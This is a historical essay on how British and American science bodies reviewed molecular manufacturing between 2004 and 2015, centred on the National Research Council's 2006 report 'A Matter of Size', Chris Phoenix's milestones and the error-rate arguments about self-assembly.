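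Damian Allis, a theoretical chemist, replied that the lack of an experimental proposal had never shown that something was impossible. He was right, but Moriarty had not claimed otherwise. Moriarty was objecting to confident forecasts, such as the claim that a full technology would almost certainly arrive within 15 years, by 2020. That forecast failed. The hydrogen step took about twenty years, until Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues did it on silicon in 2025. Progress since then has come in silicon and carbon, roughly the narrow range of solids Moriarty had in mind.

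### The reviews the academies asked for

Phoenix's charge of neglect was partly right. The government had asked when the most far-reaching applications might arrive, but the academies' detailed discussion of self-copying machines was about a robot that Phoenix and Drexler no longer thought necessary. Even a sceptical verdict on the nanofactory would have been more useful. The academies could have used arguments like Jones's to write a strong sceptical chapter without mentioning goo. Two years later, the US National Research Council took a more open view.

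However, the academies recommended that the government's chief scientific adviser commission independent reviews after two and five years, to check what officials had done and how the science had developed. They also wanted a standing group, representing many interests, to watch new technologies and identify social, ethical and safety problems as early as possible. If molecular manufacturing had begun to look practical, either the reviews or the group could have brought it back to ministers' attention. It is hard to say that the academies fully neglected the subject, although neither recommendation required anyone to examine it.

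The follow-up was mostly about nanoparticles. The government gave the two-year review to its advisory Council for Science and Technology. In October 2006 the academies told the council, in the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2006), that Britain had lost its early lead in responsible development. They blamed slow progress, above all on the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials. The council's *Nano Review* (2007) covered the academies' recommendations under headings such as chemicals regulation, workplaces and consumer products. It also had a heading for "horizon scanning", but the academies had made no recommendation about molecular manufacturing for the council to follow up.

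By the report's fifth anniversary, some people thought the concentration on particle safety had drawbacks. In a collection of reflections on the report, the Responsible Nano Forum warned that a focus on risk can keep people from discussing wider social and ethical concerns early enough. This resembles Phoenix's complaint, though the forum was not arguing for nanofactories.

### The IDEAS Factory

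British research funders took up the technical question more directly than the academies had. In January 2007 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council held a week-long workshop for scientists under a scheme called the IDEAS Factory, with Jones as its director. They were asked to find ways of making a "matter compiler", a device that would arrange atoms or molecules according to any blueprint a user supplied. (In computing, a compiler turns a written program into instructions a machine can carry out.) The organisers discussed the idea publicly on a blog, Software Control of Matter. *The new new thing* quotes a *Nature* editorial that called the blog a "taste of true upstream thinking by nanoscientists". The council then funded three projects.

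Within three years of Annex D, one of its reasons for setting the subject aside no longer held in Britain. Public money was going into programmable construction with molecules, though not into self-copying robots, and one of Drexler's best-known critics had helped direct that funding.

CRN was delighted and alarmed. In its announcement, carried in ScienceBlog's *British Breakthrough Highlights Nanotech Policy Gap*, it called the projects remarkably advanced and suggested that molecular manufacturing could arrive far sooner than people had imagined. Treder said the results showed "the critical necessity of additional work on implications and policy". Phoenix's own view of the workshop is harder to establish.

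The announcement overstated the significance of a set of research plans. The scientists hoped to finish in three to five years, by 2012 at the latest, and there is still no matter compiler. However, Treder's request for policy work didn't depend on that timetable, and the work was cheap compared with the research. In 2008 the council also gave Moriarty a grant to try Freitas and Merkle's proposals in his own laboratory, the kind of test he had asked for in 2005.

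## The National Research Council's review of 2006

The National Research Council committee that carried out the studies Congress had ordered in 2003 had 23 members, mostly from universities and industry. In February 2005 it held a three-day public workshop in Washington, where Phoenix spoke. Its report, *A Matter of Size*, came out in late September 2006. The committee took molecular manufacturing seriously, concluded that nobody could yet tell how well it would work, and called for experiments. But it barely addressed the dangers that worried Phoenix.

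### The February workshop

Two government officials opened the workshop by advising the committee to concentrate on a few subjects relevant to the NNI and avoid more far-out possibilities, as Keiper (2005) reported in *Molecular manufacturing back on the table*. The members refused, and one said the key question was whether some form of molecular manufacturing would revolutionise how people make things. Alan Goldstein of Alfred University said that if the committee didn't look into it, "we can all go home!"

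The agenda printed with the National Research Council's report lists 18 speakers, six of them advocates of molecular manufacturing, including Phoenix, Drexler and Ralph Merkle. Among the critics, Don Eigler of IBM, known for spelling out the company's name in xenon atoms, called the idea "speculation", "supposition" and "fantasy", as Keiper (2005) noted in *Molecules, machines and miracles*. Keiper also heard David Berube of the University of South Carolina say that molecular manufacturing was at least 50 years away.

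On a panel about terminology, Phoenix argued that concepts mattered more than terms, and that molecular manufacturing deserved the same respect as quantum computing, another promising theory without practical results. In what appears to be his comment below Keiper's article, he recalled saying that neither field had got past the "toy-demo stage". Another reader objected that quantum computing had well-funded laboratories, including a £10 million British programme, and that researchers had already run some of its algorithms. Molecular manufacturing had nothing comparable. Phoenix's comparison was a reasonable plea for open-mindedness, but the objection was sound because the two fields had not made equal progress.

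Phoenix was optimistic after the meeting. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quoted him from CRN's blog as saying that it "went extremely well" and that he was "pretty confident that MM [molecular manufacturing] will get a fair hearing."

### Phoenix's three milestones

The committee had asked Phoenix for a paper, and he published a revised version that March. Phoenix (2005), in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, divided the work into three milestones:

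1. Basic molecular manufacturing, in which a machine assembles precise molecules under digital control.
2. Exponential molecular manufacturing, in which such machines build more machines of the same kind.
3. Integrated molecular manufacturing, in which they combine their output into large products.

He thought researchers had almost reached the first. Shiping Liao and Nadrian Seeman had built a DNA device that they could program to guide the construction of several different DNA strands. A Japanese group had removed and replaced single silicon atoms by mechanical force alone, though it had not reported making patterns of several atoms.

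The second milestone matters most for Phoenix's risk argument, because it is where the doubling begins. He used a calculation to explain why the tools would have to be tiny. He imagined a scanning probe microscope, which can move atoms with a sharp tip, that weighs two kilograms and places ten carbon atoms a second. A carbon atom weighs about 2 × 10^-26 kilograms, so the microscope would have to place 10^26 atoms to make its own weight. That would take 10^25 seconds, or about 300 million billion years.

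A smaller tool needs far less time to make its own weight. Its mass falls with the cube of its length, and it can work faster in proportion as it gets shorter, so the time falls with the fourth power of its length. At a millionth of the size, or 100 nanometres, the time is about ten seconds. (Phoenix gave 100 seconds because of an arithmetic error, which weakened his own case.) The calculation assumes ten million operations a second, which he said was about ten times faster than the fastest known enzymes. But he thought even 10,000 seconds would be good enough, so the tool could be a thousand times slower.

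The calculation shows how productive such a tool would be if it worked, but not how to build one or how often it would misplace an atom. CRN's press release quoted Phoenix as saying that dividing the problem into stages "shows that it can be achieved step by step", which was too strong. In the paper, he acknowledged that most possible approaches had never been studied and that nobody had worked out a complete set of reactions for building solids like diamond.

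### How the committee widened its task

Congress had asked only about self-assembly. The committee found self-assembly plainly feasible for making materials and simple devices, since manufacturers already used it for membranes and medical sensors. It then "elected to address in addition a broader question": whether manufacturing systems could build complex products from many components with molecular precision.

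The committee found no "bright line" between self-assembly and more complicated manufacturing. A bacterial ribosome, for example, has about 55 different proteins and several pieces of RNA that assemble themselves in a test tube, but other ribosomes have to make the proteins first. This inquiry came close to the study the House had wanted in 2003, and Phoenix got his fair hearing on feasibility.

### Why errors limit self-assembly

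The committee's main argument against relying on simple self-assembly was that it has no mechanism for correcting mistakes. It made the argument in words, but the arithmetic is short. If each joining step fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is one in a million, a product that takes a million steps comes out perfect about 37% of the time, and one that takes ten million steps about 0.005% of the time. Lowering *p* would help, but the random thermal motion that brings the parts together also causes errors. Cooling the mixture reduces these errors but soon makes assembly unacceptably slow.

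Error correction greatly increases the yield. Suppose a manufacturer makes the ten-million-step product out of 10,000 blocks, each needing 1,000 steps. About 99.9% of the blocks will be perfect. If the manufacturer finds and discards all the others, errors can remain only from the 10,000 or so steps that join the blocks, and about 99% of the finished products will be perfect. The inspection has to be very good, though, because missing one faulty block in ten reduces the yield to about 36%.

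The committee had in mind this kind of sorting between stages and ways of restricting how the parts can move. Phoenix's paper also relied on spare parts. If a device has less than a 3% chance of failing, he wrote, a group of eight devices plus one spare is more reliable than a single device. With a 1% failure rate, for example, the group fails about 0.34% of the time. Treating each group as a device and adding spares again lowers this to 0.04%, and a third round lowers it to about six in a million. Three rounds add about 42% to the mass. The method works only if the failures are independent, so it would not help with a design fault that every device shared.

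Because a nanofactory would build in stages, the committee's argument doesn't rule one out, but it does show how accurate the first stage has to be. Phoenix cited preliminary arguments for failure rates between one in 10^9 and one in 10^15 operations. About 37% of his billion-atom blocks would be perfect at the first rate, and nearly 100% at the second. At the roughly 3% failure rate of the best carbon placements so far, a part with only 100 atoms would be built correctly about once in twenty attempts.

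### The verdict on molecular manufacturing

The committee took the technical case for molecular manufacturing mainly from *Nanosystems*. It agreed that Drexler's arguments used accepted scientific knowledge, and it identified no errors in them. But machines that made large objects cheaply would need a very low error rate, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency, and many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in a laboratory.

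This put the work outside ordinary science and engineering. The committee compared it to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 analysis of space travel by rocket and to then-current studies of space elevators. Supporters and skeptics could both take encouragement from the comparison, since rockets did reach space but no one has yet built a space elevator.

The committee also saw a problem with the order of construction, because it thought builders might readily make rigid three-dimensional structures of the kind Drexler described, but only with tools that did not yet exist. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. The arguments therefore "do not yet constitute a research strategy or a research plan".

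The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of chemical reactions such systems would manage, or their error rates, speed and energy efficiency. Nobody could therefore say with confidence how complex or how perfect the products would be. The best research path was also unpredictable. The committee thought it most appropriate to fund investigators who could produce experimental demonstrations that "link to abstract models and guide long-term vision". It suggested starting with a few basic experimental steps and some proof-of-principle studies that would be useful in their own right.

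The review was a little more encouraging about lithography, the process that prints circuits on silicon chips, and found no fundamental physical barrier to lithography at the scale of atoms. If manufacturers kept halving the smallest feature size about every five years, starting from 90 nanometres, they would reach that scale in about 40 years. That would be in the mid-2040s, more than a decade after the latest date in Phoenix's forecast, although printing patterns on a surface is a much more limited ability than running a nanofactory.

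The remark about a missing research plan was somewhat unfair to Phoenix. His March paper recommended studies of friction, molecular motors, reliability and other topics. In May 2005 CRN released a second study of his that proposed steps from existing technology to advanced molecular machine systems, according to Treder (2005), in *Moving Closer to a Manufacturing Revolution*. Several of the 27 notes in the committee's chapter cite Drexler, and none cite Phoenix. But the March paper only listed topics to investigate. Phoenix himself wrote that a detailed roadmap would have to wait until researchers understood the different approaches better, so he and the committee disagreed only slightly.

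### Sceptical and favourable readings

The chapter gave sceptics plenty of support. According to the committee, most nanoscale scientists and engineers thought it was too early to predict what such systems could ultimately do. In the report's summary, the National Research Council added that the committee had not learned of any verifiable experiments that would support a reliable prediction of feasibility. Keiper reported that one member, Thomas Hartwick, had complained at the workshop that it drove him "crazy" when people made calculations without considering the problems of manufacturing. At the same session, Drexler asked for "a clear endorsement" of atomically precise molecular machine systems as a natural and important goal, but did not get one.

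The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* was still favourable. Its writer admitted that some advocates might have wanted more, but thought the chapter "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC", and welcomed the call for proof-of-principle studies. The writer guessed that Peter Diamandis, who sat on both the committee and Foresight's board, had a big role in this part. Drexler was still drawing attention to the committee's recommendations in a January 2010 blog post about the study.

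Diamandis's influence is only a guess, and the 12 outside experts who reviewed the American draft included a critic, George Whitesides, whose objection about energy appears in the British academies' Annex D. The chapter supports Foresight's view that the idea was worth testing, but not the claim that molecular manufacturing was inevitable, which Phoenix made in 2004, or the claim that it was fantasy.

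The review was less useful as advice to Congress. *Assessing the Nanotech Revolution*, in The New Atlantis, had expressed hope in spring 2005 for a clear recommendation on whether federal money should go to molecular manufacturing. The committee described the kind of experiment that deserved funding, but did not say how much to spend or which agency should spend it. It is unclear whether Phoenix or CRN responded publicly to the finished report.

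### The risks the committee left out

Phoenix wanted officials to study the possible effects of molecular manufacturing as well as its feasibility, so a verdict on feasibility could address only half of his complaint. Congress had given the committee a second task that could have covered those effects. The National Research Council's *Statement of Task* repeats the six topics from the act's study of responsible development, including self-replicating machines and defensive technologies.

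The committee set most of this aside. It explained in the preface that assessing the need for standards on "more futuristic" subjects, such as the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence, would be "premature and speculative at best". It preferred to address "potential real risks rather than perceived risks". Chapter 4, on responsible development, deals with the toxicity of nanomaterials, worker safety and chemicals regulation. The National Research Council acknowledged there that ethical and social concerns were "not a central issue" for the committee. The chapter does not discuss self-replicating machines, and its only recommendation was for more research on environmental, health and safety effects.

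This choice is defensible, because the committee had decided to cover only topics with at least some reliable data, and it is hard to write safety standards for machines nobody has designed. But the committee also found that nobody could predict how capable these systems would become, which is not a reason to think the risks are small. Chapter 4 even discusses taking precautions before science has established that a technology is harmful, and gives the example of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up voluntary safety guidelines for research on recombinant DNA. The committee could at least have suggested warning signs for the government to look for, such as a molecular tool that makes working parts for another such tool.

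Kathleen Rest, a committee member from the Union of Concerned Scientists, had told the workshop in February that the members still hadn't really discussed whether molecular manufacturing was desirable. Phoenix's paper did not help much with that question. In the published version he mentioned that a government or large corporation might launch a programme like the Manhattan Project, but he said nothing about weapons or a first strike.

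The committee held another workshop in March 2005, on responsible development, but Phoenix did not speak at it. The National Research Council published summaries of the talks. Most concern nanomaterials, but one session covered defensive technologies, human enhancement and ethics. Rosalyn Berne, an ethicist at the University of Virginia, said that 26 to 32% of NNI funds went to military purposes. She asked what kinds of weapons countries ought to develop, and warned that nanotechnology was likely to erode the rules of a fair battlefield. The projects she listed included weapons meant to inflict severe pain from a distance and radar-resistant materials for unmanned vehicles. Her talk was close to Phoenix's concerns, although she did not mention molecular manufacturing.

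The committee also heard about two studies of public opinion. Jane Macoubrie had given groups of citizens information about nanotechnology and asked what they feared. They ranked military uses, including another arms race, as the most important danger. Dietram Scheufele of the University of Wisconsin had surveyed 706 people, who worried most about losing their privacy and least about self-replicating robots. They also mentioned a new arms race. Like Phoenix, the public seems to have been more worried about an arms race than about grey goo, though probably few of these people were thinking about nanofactories. The committee did not take up the arms race in Chapter 4.

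In June 2005, between the workshops and the report, Treder complained in IEET's *Does 10% = Halfway?* that there had not been "anything approaching an adequate study" of what molecular manufacturing would mean for society and the environment. CRN had proposed thirty studies to begin filling that gap, which the NRC's report left open.

### What became of the advice

The report's call for experiments was not among the six formal recommendations in its summary. Those recommendations covered subjects such as budgets, education and the safety of nanomaterials. None concerned molecular manufacturing, so federal agencies could follow all six without funding any experiments in mechanosynthesis.

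Molecular manufacturing received little money after the review. The NNI's agencies spent about $1.1 billion in 2005. Phoenix estimated worldwide spending on molecular manufacturing in 2014 at around $1 million, about a thousandth of that. He was an advocate making a rough guess, but even if he was wrong by a factor of ten, the field remained tiny.

Attention to risk remained focused on nanomaterials. In December 2008 another NRC committee criticised the federal strategy for research on their health and environmental effects. The committee had examined what research would ensure that nanomaterials did no significant harm, according to a summary carried by beSpacific. David Rejeski, who had spoken at the February 2005 workshop, said the Bush administration had ignored repeated calls for a better plan and had "gambled with public health and safety", as quoted in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Panel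 Blasts Federal Nanotech Risk Research Strategy* (2008). His charge of neglect resembled Phoenix's, but it concerned the risks that Phoenix thought were getting most of the attention.

A month later, in *Nanotechnology*, the philosopher Ronald Sandler (2009) disputed the kind of reasoning the committee had used in its preface, listing "Too Soon to Tell" first among three misconceptions about the field's social and ethical issues.

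The philanthropic investigation for which Phoenix was interviewed in 2014 led to a 2015 assessment by the Open Philanthropy Project, which had grown out of GiveWell. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* found little consensus on whether the technology was feasible, how to develop it, or when it might arrive, if ever. Its possible goals for a funder included reaching a consensus on feasibility, which had been the purpose of the House's study in 2003, and reducing the risks from military applications, a subject the NRC committee had left out.
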